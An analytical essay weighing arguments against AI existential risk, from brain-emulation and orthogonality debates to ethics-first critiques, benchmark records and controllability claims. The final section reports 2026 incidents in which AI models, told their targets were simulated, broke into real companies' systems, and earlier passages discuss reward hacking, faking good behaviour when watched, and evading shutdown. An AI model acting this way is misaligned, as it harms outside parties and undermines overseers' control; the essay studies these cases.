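2. The only way to build it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Emulating a system in software requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system, so AGI is impossible.

"Complex" has a technical meaning here. In a review of the book, Simon (2023) lists some features of complex systems. They draw on a steady source of energy, so they do not settle into equilibrium. Their boundary with their surroundings keeps shifting. They are also chaotic, meaning that small initial differences can lead to large ones later.

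The second step is the weakest. Aircraft fly without flapping their wings, and a chess program beats grandmasters without emulating their brains. Landgrebe and Smith reply that successes in games such as Go come from closed settings with fixed rules. This is a good reason not to generalise from games, but it does not show that copying the brain is the only way to succeed elsewhere.

Even if the fourth step is true, it may not matter, because people cope without exactly predicting the weather, the stock market or each other, and a machine could match them without predicting any better. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that the book shows at most a practical impossibility, given current mathematical techniques, not a logical one.

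Conversation is the fairest test, because Landgrebe and Smith made a definite prediction about it. They argued that nobody can collect representative samples of human dialogue from which a neural network could learn, and one chapter section is titled "Why conversation machines are doomed to fail". OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after the university's announcement, and people now have long conversations with chatbots about subjects their developers never planned for. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that this is not true mastery of language, and no progress short of AGI can strictly refute the word "never". But if they had been right about the samples, chatbots should still be about as frustrating as the bank computers they complain about.

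The book also makes an argument about inner nature, following Searle. A dollar bill is money only because people treat it as money. Landgrebe and Smith argue that a computer's operations are likewise mental only because people interpret them that way, so a machine will never be conscious. Nothing an AI system does could refute this argument. But Landgrebe and Smith accept that it leaves open whether a machine could imitate a conscious being's behaviour, and they rely on the mathematical argument to rule that out.

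### Can high intelligence serve any goal?

Someone could accept that machines will be very capable and pursue goals, but expect a highly intelligent machine to choose good ones. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is meant to counter that expectation. According to the thesis, how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on which final goals it could have.

The thesis depends on what intelligence means. Bostrom defines it roughly as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom adds that even if moral truths exist and motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a machine might be superb at planning but lack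 whatever it takes to grasp them.

With intelligence defined this way, the thesis is hard to deny, but it concerns only what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for sliding from saying that hostile AI is possible to treating it as likely. The criticism is justified, because the likelihood of a bad goal depends on how developers build and train the system, and the thesis doesn't settle that.

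Müller and Cannon object that the usual argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, AI would need general intelligence, like ours but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which means finding ways to reach a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. The objection casts doubt on the loss-of-control premise, because a generally intelligent AI might correct its own bad goals.

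Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. People who fear AI suppose that the program could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. To do so, it would have to think about the world outside the game. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't then also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They argue that humans sometimes reflect on their goals and change them, so a superintelligence should be able to as well. They accept that AI with only instrumental intelligence could cause very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

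Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider whether to change its goal but would decide by the standard it already has. Suppose a paperclip-making AI considers protecting ecosystems instead. It would compare how many paperclips each goal would produce, and would nearly always keep the one it has. It might switch if a more powerful AI offered it a mountain of paperclips, but only for the sake of those paperclips. Häggström also points out that intelligence helps an agent reject false beliefs, so a cleverer machine is no more likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means only "better for winning at Go", the claim that sparing humanity is better may be false from the machine's point of view.

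Häggström admits that this reply could fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent who knows them must act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and he doubts that they all hold. Even if they did, people might not be safe. If morality required as much pleasure as possible, a perfectly moral machine might replace humans with something that feels more pleasure. Häggström also concedes that his reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal.

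Häggström's reply answers the charge that "intelligence" changes its meaning. Predicting that a power cut would end the game is different from deciding that people are more important than the game, which is a choice about what to value. A con artist can understand how much his victims will suffer and cheat them anyway. But the paperclip machine has a single fixed goal only by assumption. People have many goals and revise them by weighing one against another. An AI system trained on human writing may be more like a person in this respect, which would make it more likely to reflect on its goals than the paperclip example suggests.

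A system's behaviour would not easily show who is right. Testers might, for example, ask an AI system to break into a company's computers and tell it that the company is simulated, unaware that they have connected it to the internet. If the system found signs that the company was real but carried on, it would be general enough to break into real computers and still fail to reconsider its task when it should. But this would be only weak evidence against Müller and Cannon, because the system would have had a reason to think that nothing was at stake, and a more intelligent one might have stopped.

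A better test would give increasingly capable models a harmful goal and record how often each abandons it. Researchers would also have to find out whether a model dropped the goal through its own reasoning or because its developers had trained it to refuse.

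## The objection that present harms should come first

Some of the strongest critics of AI catastrophe warnings have spent years studying how AI affects people now. They think the warnings put imagined victims ahead of real ones. The best-known defenders of this position are the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the philosopher Émile Torres.

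In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter cited Stochastic Parrots, a well-known paper on the dangers of language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter ignored harms already under way: companies were exploiting workers and taking people's data, fake text and images were spreading, and a few people were gaining too much power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their products do. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

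Ethics-first critics often make four claims together:

- AI already does serious harm, and governments do too little about it.
- Talk of extinction takes attention and money away from that harm.
- The values behind the talk are objectionable.
- The catastrophe is implausible anyway.

Only the claim of implausibility bears on whether a catastrophe will happen. AI could still kill everyone even if governments neglected biased policing software and the people who warn of extinction had terrible values. The distraction claim also needs support from one of the others, because if a catastrophe were likely, talking only about biased software would itself be a distraction.

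### Harms that have already happened

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender list many present harms, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that underpays workers. They also report that contractors label disturbing material so that chatbots won't produce it, and that some employers lay people off and rehire them for less to correct the AI's mistakes.

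Few people on either side deny that such harms exist, but the claim that catastrophe is implausible is much weaker. Hanna and Bender compare language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toy that answers questions with stock phrases, and say that the models cannot understand or reason. Horgan's *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* reports that they regard predictions of doom as another kind of hype, because such predictions imply that AI has extraordinary powers. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) reports that Bender still held in January 2026 that current AI has little in common with the thinking machines of science fiction. But people now use language models to write working software, which a Magic 8 Ball could not do. The argument about understanding has the same weakness as Searle's Chinese room, since a machine may not need to understand a plan to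 carry it out.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that people should become more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe because, in sixty years of research, AI had not begun to improve itself in a runaway cycle or scheme against its makers. This is weak evidence, since for nearly all of that time no program was capable of doing either.

The ethics-first critics' argument doesn't depend on AI being weak. An employer can do harm by replacing staff with a system that does their job badly, and can replace many more of them if the system works well.

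### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres make the fullest case that the values behind the warnings are objectionable. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL, which Torres explains in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*:

- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to enhance themselves, perhaps to the point of immortality.
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, in the late 1980s and early 1990s.
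- Singularitarianism expects technology to start advancing faster than anyone can follow, perhaps because AI improves itself.
- Cosmism looks forward to humans merging with technology and spreading through space.
- Rationalism is a community, formed around the website LessWrong, whose members try to reason better.
- Effective altruism uses evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism treats effects on the far future as one of the most important considerations in ethics.

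Gebru and Torres, as summarised in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), trace transhumanism to twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They find the same discriminatory attitudes and obsession with IQ among leading figures today. They say the TESCREAL movements share members and rich donors, and expect AGI to bring either paradise or doom. On this account, the people racing to build AGI and the people terrified of it belong to the same family of movements. They argue that this lets companies call themselves guardians of humanity's safety while releasing unsafe products.

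Disputes about priority are mostly about longtermism. Torres cites Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain 10^58 digital people, and compares it with the 1.3 billion people who live in poverty today. With numbers that large, even a tiny change in the probability of that future can outweigh the needs of people alive now. An action that raised the probability by one in 10^40 would be worth 10^18 lives on average, which is hundreds of millions of times the number of people in poverty.

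Torres fears that people who reason like this will neglect the living or even harm them. When someone asked Yudkowsky how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that enough should survive to form "a viable reproductive population".

### Objections to the TESCREAL argument

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the acronym helps outsiders see what Silicon Valley's quarrelling factions have in common. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs it covers as holding them all. A person can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets.

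James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defend a left-wing futurism, have linked the attack on TESCREAL to conspiracy theories. They were still disputing the acronym on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025). "Conspiracy theory" seems too harsh, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both early Extropians and someone can point out that overlap without alleging a plot.

Brennan's best objection is that people who worry about AI mostly don't rely on astronomical numbers of future people. They tend to expect powerful AI within decades and to think the danger is substantial. Someone who gives future people no weight and puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 1% would still expect 80 million deaths on average (8 billion × 0.01). So the warning would hold even if all of Torres's criticisms of longtermism were correct.

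The history of eugenics doesn't make the warning false either. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers of every political persuasion use.

The most persuasive argument in Gebru and Torres's paper does not depend on this history. Engineers can test a system built for a specific job, but they can't design proper tests for one meant to do everything, because nobody can list what it should and shouldn't be used for. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build systems with a clear and limited purpose. This is an argument that AGI would be unsafe, and many people who fear extinction would agree. According to Brennan, Torres even supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

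Brennan also attacks Torres for opposing economic growth and technological progress. That criticism may be fair to Torres, but people can object to wrongful arrests without opposing either.

### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. One possible answer is that people who hear about extinction might worry less about everything else.

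Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in style.

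The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the effect on those ratings.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
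| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

Only one of the six ratings fell. That drop just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the third and largest study. Only the rise of 0.18 remained clearly significant after the correction. Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, so the public does not seem to be neglecting immediate harms.

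Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". Survey participants can rate every danger 10 out of 10, but research councils have limited money and parliaments have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the experiments as evidence against the distraction of individuals from present harms but leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The experiments also can't show what years of alarming coverage would do, since participants read only five headlines.

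Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that extinction messages have not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, people who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk more about present harms.

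### Where money and lawmakers' time have gone

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the institutional version of the distraction argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves.
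- It lets companies steer public discussion toward the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that these effects distract from current harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They find little support for the argument. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. Executives dominate policy debates in other industries too, usually by playing down dangers, as tobacco companies did. (Whether AI companies promote fears of catastrophe for gain is a separate question.) In 2024, California's governor signed several laws against deepfakes but vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

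Swoboda and colleagues also rely on data from Erich Grunewald's *Attention on existential risk from AI*, which found that interest in AI ethics, measured partly by Google searches, had held steady or grown. Organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding. The UK House of Lords said that fears of AI threatening human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

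This evidence refutes the idea that extinction has crowded out every other concern, but it doesn't rule out some loss of attention to present harms. ChatGPT made people more interested in every aspect of AI, so attention to present harms could have grown and still be smaller than it would have been without the focus on extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the letter that Gebru and colleagues attacked, though that doesn't make the analysis wrong.

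The critics' figures are no better. Gebru and Torres count tens of billions of dollars from billionaires to the TESCREAL movements, but that total covers all the movements together, so it can't be used to work out how much went to preventing extinction or what the money would otherwise have funded. A fairer test would follow funders with fixed AI research budgets and see which projects lost funding when existential risk became popular. None of the studies cited here has done this.

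### Two arguments for relying on human choices

One of the two other popular arguments that Swoboda and colleagues examine is the argument from human frailty. Its proponents claim that AI can threaten humanity only if people are careless, gullible or malicious. They conclude that because society already has reason to tackle those failings, it has little need to spend much on studying superintelligence.

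Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter. That seems right, since engineers study how reactors melt down even though nuclear accidents usually involve human error. If a defender insists that every disaster comes from some human failing, the argument becomes trivial and gives no guidance on what to fix.

According to the checkpoints argument, people will have many chances to stop before AI causes a catastrophe. For one to happen, they would have to build a superintelligence, let it control the resources it needs, automate the economy, let it gain access to terrible weapons and then fail to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about such a machine is "don't build one".

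Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints offer little protection, because a superintelligence could hack into weapons systems, manipulate people and copy itself before anyone could switch it off. Not building it is more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger in time and cooperate. No leading AI company joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023.

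Their reply works best if superintelligence arrives suddenly. If AI improves slowly, people will meet some of these checkpoints while the machines are still fairly easy to stop.

### Small harms that add up

Perhaps the two camps are worried about different stages of the same disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts the usual "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligence suddenly destroys humanity, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative version, smaller AI harms wear down society's ability to recover, until a shock that it would once have survived causes permanent collapse. Climate change builds up in a similar way, from emissions that are individually trivial.

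Kasirzadeh takes the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A small fault spreads through a network and grows as other systems react to it, much as one trading error can set off a chain of automated trades. Past some threshold, the whole network changes abruptly.

Kasirzadeh imagines this happening in 2040. Deepfakes have made reasonable public debate nearly impossible, and hackers use household devices to attack power grids. Small laboratories design new pathogens with AI, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For example, a public that no longer believes any news would struggle to agree on who attacked the grid. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already suggested that present-day AI could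 worsen existential risks from other sources. Kasirzadeh's scenario differs from gradual disempowerment, in which people could lose their influence while the economy boomed.

The scenario shows how a collapse might happen, but not how likely it is. The weakest step is the claim that society could not recover. Europe recovered from the Black Death and two world wars. Harm also often prompts people to correct the problem, as when banks improve their security after a wave of fraud. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries but assumes that society becomes more fragile overall.

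Even if the account is right, it only partly connects concern about present harms with concern about catastrophe. It makes surveillance and deepfakes urgent because they could contribute to a collapse. If the police arrest a man because software confused his face with someone else's, they have wronged him whether or not civilisation is in danger, but a person who cared only about collapse could still give his case the lowest priority. Cooperation on laws looks easier, because the disclosure rules that Gebru and colleagues want would help both people investigating biased systems and people investigating dangerous ones.

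### Agreeing on the odds but not on the priority

Suppose Clara and David advise a charity that can afford only one of two projects. The first would correct a biased hospital program and is certain to save 200 lives. The second would fund research that reduces by one in ten million the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people. The figures are invented, and both advisers accept them. The table shows the average number of lives each project saves, counted in four ways.

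| Way of counting | Hospital project | Extinction research |
|---|---|---|
| Every living person counts equally | 200 | 800 |
| Victims of injustice count five times | 1,000 | 800 |
| Chances below one in a million count for nothing | 200 | 0 |
| 100 billion future people count as well | 200 | 10,800 |

Clara may choose the hospital because it is treating some patients unjustly, and she thinks society owes them more than it owes people who face a risk nobody has yet imposed. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes the related complaint that rich countries try to reduce future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". David may choose the research because he counts people who aren't born yet. Brennan points out that most people already do this to some extent when they care about climate change, which will mostly harm future generations.

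Clara could also say that the research will almost certainly achieve nothing. That is true, but someone who ignored small chances would turn down every one of ten thousand such projects, which together would lower the risk by about one in a thousand and so save 8 million lives on average.

The choice here depends on values because the two projects' expected benefits are fairly close. If the research lowered the risk by one in ten thousand, it would save at least 800,000 lives on average and be the better choice under all four ways of counting. If it lowered the risk by only one in a hundred billion, the hospital would always be the better choice. Brennan claims in one place that the real dispute between Torres and the longtermists is about facts, and in another that it is entirely about what utopia should look like. These claims contradict each other, but the first is right whenever the two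 sides' estimates are far enough apart.

In practice, Clara and David would struggle to agree on the figures. The hospital could count how many more patients survived, but nobody could observe a fall of one in ten million in the risk of extinction. This is a good reason to favour present harms when the estimates are close, because people working on them can see whether their efforts helped and change course if they didn't.

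## Technical doubts about capability and loss of control

Some AI researchers think AI catastrophe is unlikely for technical reasons. Some doubt capability, because they expect current methods to stall before reaching general intelligence. Others doubt loss of control, because they expect people to keep even very capable systems in check. Many sceptics hold both views. AI's recent results in mathematics are mainly evidence about capability, while a series of break-ins that AI models carried out during tests in 2026 is mainly evidence about control.

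### Why current methods might stall

Most leading AI systems are large language models. Developers first train them to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta until late 2025, thinks a system needs a world model to plan. A world model predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action, just as a person can foresee that pushing a glass off a table will break it. Brown University (2026) reports his view that such a model must learn from video, audio and other noisy data, and that language models are essentially a dead end. At Davos in January, he said that language models can pass the bar exam and write code but "don't really deal with the real world". He gave this as the reason why nobody has a household robot or a car that can drive itself anywhere (Fortune, 2026).

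Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, doubts that neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, reliably learn rules from examples. *“Math is hard” — if you are an LLM* (Marcus, 2023) discusses a model that still made mistakes in multiplication after researchers had trained it on 50 million arithmetic records. Marcus concludes that the model had not learned the rule, because a child who has learned it can multiply numbers she has never seen. He wants to combine neural networks with symbolic programs, which follow exact rules. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) argues that "pure scaling", training larger models on more data, has failed to produce AGI.

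François Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI. He thinks that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and that larger models mostly gain memorised skills. Each of his ARC puzzles shows a few examples of a pattern, and the solver has to work out the rule. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.5, a much larger model than its predecessors, scored about 10% on them, while people consistently scored above 95%.

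LeCun, Marcus and Chollet object to a method, not to the idea that machines could match people. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion, and if it builds the kind of AI he describes, the capability premise may prove true. Someone convinced by these arguments should therefore expect AGI later, or from a different kind of system, but has little reason to think it will never come.

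### How their forecasts have fared

Chollet's tests provide the clearest record. ARC Prize has released three versions, each meant to expand on the one before.

| Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 (2020) | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o (2024) | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 (December 2024) | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Best competition entry (2025) | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.5 (May 2026) | 0.43% |
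| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

The score for o3 surprised Chollet, who wrote that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating (Willison, 2024). Earlier that year, he had said that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) still held that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". The 2025 competition seemed to leave plenty of room for doubt, since none of the 1,455 teams scored above 24% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*).

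ARC-AGI-3 puts the solver into unfamiliar games without explaining the rules or the goal. The best models scored below 1% in May, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Four months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where a model keeps only the notes it writes down. It scored 99.9% when the testers also let it retain its hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize acknowledges in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people to learn a game. With retained reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful human on 96% of levels.

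Chollet then said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and he brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). He may still be right that pretraining alone had plateaued, because newer models also gain from further training and from working longer on each answer. But he was too pessimistic about how soon the industry would get past the plateau.

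He and his colleagues don't call Astra AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and his co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A high score can also be hard to interpret, because a system may find the right answer by a method that fails on the next problem. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls the science of whether AI can reason "far from settled". Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who has studied AI and human thinking for four decades, now has mixed feelings about an AI test she once liked, according to Riley's *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (2026).

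While playing, Astra also wrote down each game's rules in a compact shorthand and used them to plan its moves. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found this "vindicating", since he had argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. The result is more awkward for LeCun, because it suggests that a system descended from language models can work out how a new environment behaves. He could fairly reply that a small game with exact rules is very different from a video of a busy kitchen.

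LeCun has not softened his view. In the summer he called language models "completely useless" for real signals such as industrial video, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). Imperatrice's *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* (2026) reports that he joked in November that an AI that still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence. Waymo's driverless cars partly answer him, but they are specialised systems without the general physical competence he has in mind. However, physical clumsiness is only partly reassuring, because an AI could do great harm through computers alone.

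### The wave of results in mathematics

In June 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best model had solved six or seven of ten research-level problems. By August, OpenAI had announced solutions to ten major open problems, including one that the mathematician Timothy Gowers had not necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime. Yet in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) doubted that AI was better than all humans at all of mathematics, because if it were, it would have produced many more results, given its speed.

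In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, up from a best score of about 5% in July 2025. OpenAI released a broad range of other results in October. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 connected to prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs. Aaronson (2026) used the title *The stochastic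 parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* to mock people who think language models merely repeat text.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it shows AGI has arrived. Alpöge guided the work for months, and Marcus thinks current AI could not have done it alone. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which did not lead to much else.

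His argument about multiplication now looks like a poor guide to what AI would achieve, even if it correctly described the model he was discussing. He can reply that the Riemann proof relied on Lean, a symbolic program, and so came from roughly the kind of hybrid he had recommended. That defends his theory well but makes it much less reassuring, because if hybrids work and companies are already building them, the limits of language models on their own do little to slow AI down.

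His predictions for specific years are harder to judge. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus considered nearly all of his seven main predictions for 2024 correct, with a possible exception for o3. He later counted 16 of his 17 most confident predictions for 2025 as correct. But he scored the predictions himself, and several were about prices and profits, which have little to do with whether AI will become dangerous.

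At the end of 2025, Marcus also predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. After Astra's release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Brockman gave no definition and that researchers have no generally accepted test. Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed a test that gives people who disagree about the definition something they can check. They listed ten very different tasks and said that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality.

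### Which tasks a computer can check

The best remaining argument for doubting AI's capabilities is that mathematics is unusually easy for machines to practise. *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* (Kruer, 2026) argues that developers can teach a model almost any specific task if they can define success exactly, but that the model may fail at even a slightly different task. Theorems are ideal for this kind of training because the problem statement already defines success, and it is very hard to get a wrong proof past the proof checker Lean.

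For most other work, an expert has to define success, which can take more effort than the work itself. Kruer gives the example of computer processors, where a typical project has about three engineers specifying and checking the design for every one who designs it. An AI that could design a processor in an afternoon would therefore not remove most of the labour.

Astra's scores fit this account fairly well. It scored 97.6% in mathematics, while the AGI Society lists its scores as 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. But its success at unfamiliar games counts against the idea that models can handle only tasks close to their training. The games are an intermediate case, since nobody explained the goals to Astra but each level had a definite solution.

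In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) said that OpenAI's mathematical system could be a real step toward AGI or have "no generality whatsoever", and complained that the company had revealed too little for anyone to tell which.

Yudkowsky draws an alarming conclusion from much the same observation. In a comment quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he argues that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. He adds that only a week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, forecasters had expected it in 2035.

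The disagreement is partly about which tasks a computer can check. Hacking is one, because an attempted break-in either works or fails. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on a cybersecurity test called ExploitBench. Parts of AI research can also be checked, since engineers can measure whether a new model beats the old one. Running a company or designing a biological weapon is harder to practise this way, because success depends on people or on slow experiments. If Kruer is right, AI may become dangerous in some areas long before it is general. That would weaken the usual story of superintelligence but leave misuse as a serious possibility.

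### Designed, gradual and well defended

People who expect AI to stay controllable often argue that it will have only the drives its makers give it. In their view, animals compete and fight for survival because they evolved, whereas engineers design AI.

The usual reply is that developers reward good results and let training find a way to produce them, rather than designing a language model's behaviour directly. The result may be reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the measure of success without doing what people wanted, like a pupil who gets full marks by finding the answer sheet. Kruer, who doubts that AI is close to general intelligence, thinks only careful specification can solve this problem. And instrumental convergence doesn't depend on evolved instincts, since staying switched on is useful for almost any task.

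Training under human direction can still achieve a lot. Breeders turned wolves into dogs without knowing any genetics. But they could select only for behaviour they saw, and wolves had no reason to fake tameness when watched, whereas an AI system might.

LeCun's own version of the design argument applies to the kind of AI he wants, not to today's systems. In a talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he says he wants AI that is controllable and safe "by design", and contrasts it with language models, which developers try to make safe through further training. Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026) reports that he called agents built on language models, which carry out tasks by themselves, "a recipe for disaster". His confidence that AI can be controlled therefore depends on his doubt that language models will reach AGI. If they reach it before his alternative does, then by his own account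 the first AGI will not be safe by design.

Gradual progress is a separate reason for optimism. If AI improves step by step, each fault should appear while the system is still weak enough for people to correct it. But this works only if corrections keep up with improvements. Pixel Magazine reports ARC-AGI-3 scores of 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, so developers saw intermediate steps between May's scores and Astra's. However, those steps all came within about four months, which is very little time to study one system before the next arrives.

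Defences may improve as well, because a model that can find a weakness in software can help the software's owner repair it. But an attacker needs only one unrepaired weakness, and many organisations are slow to install repairs even when they have them. Better AI may help a well-run bank more than it helps attackers, while leaving a small hospital more vulnerable to attack.

### When tests reached real systems

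In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that everything was simulated, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

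Other companies had similar accidents. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026) report that Meta and Google confirmed break-ins by their own models.

A sceptic can say that the models had been told they were in a simulation and were doing what their testers had asked, and that humans made the original mistake. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude wanted freedom or power. The companies could still stop their models, so no one lost control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it.

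All of this is fair, but the incidents weaken the optimistic arguments in other ways. No engineer designed the models to ignore signs that a target was real. The models also got past the system owners' defences. If several leading companies can make this sort of mistake while testing for danger, the safeguards around ordinary use probably contain mistakes too. The incidents are better evidence that AI can do unintended harm than that it would resist correction.

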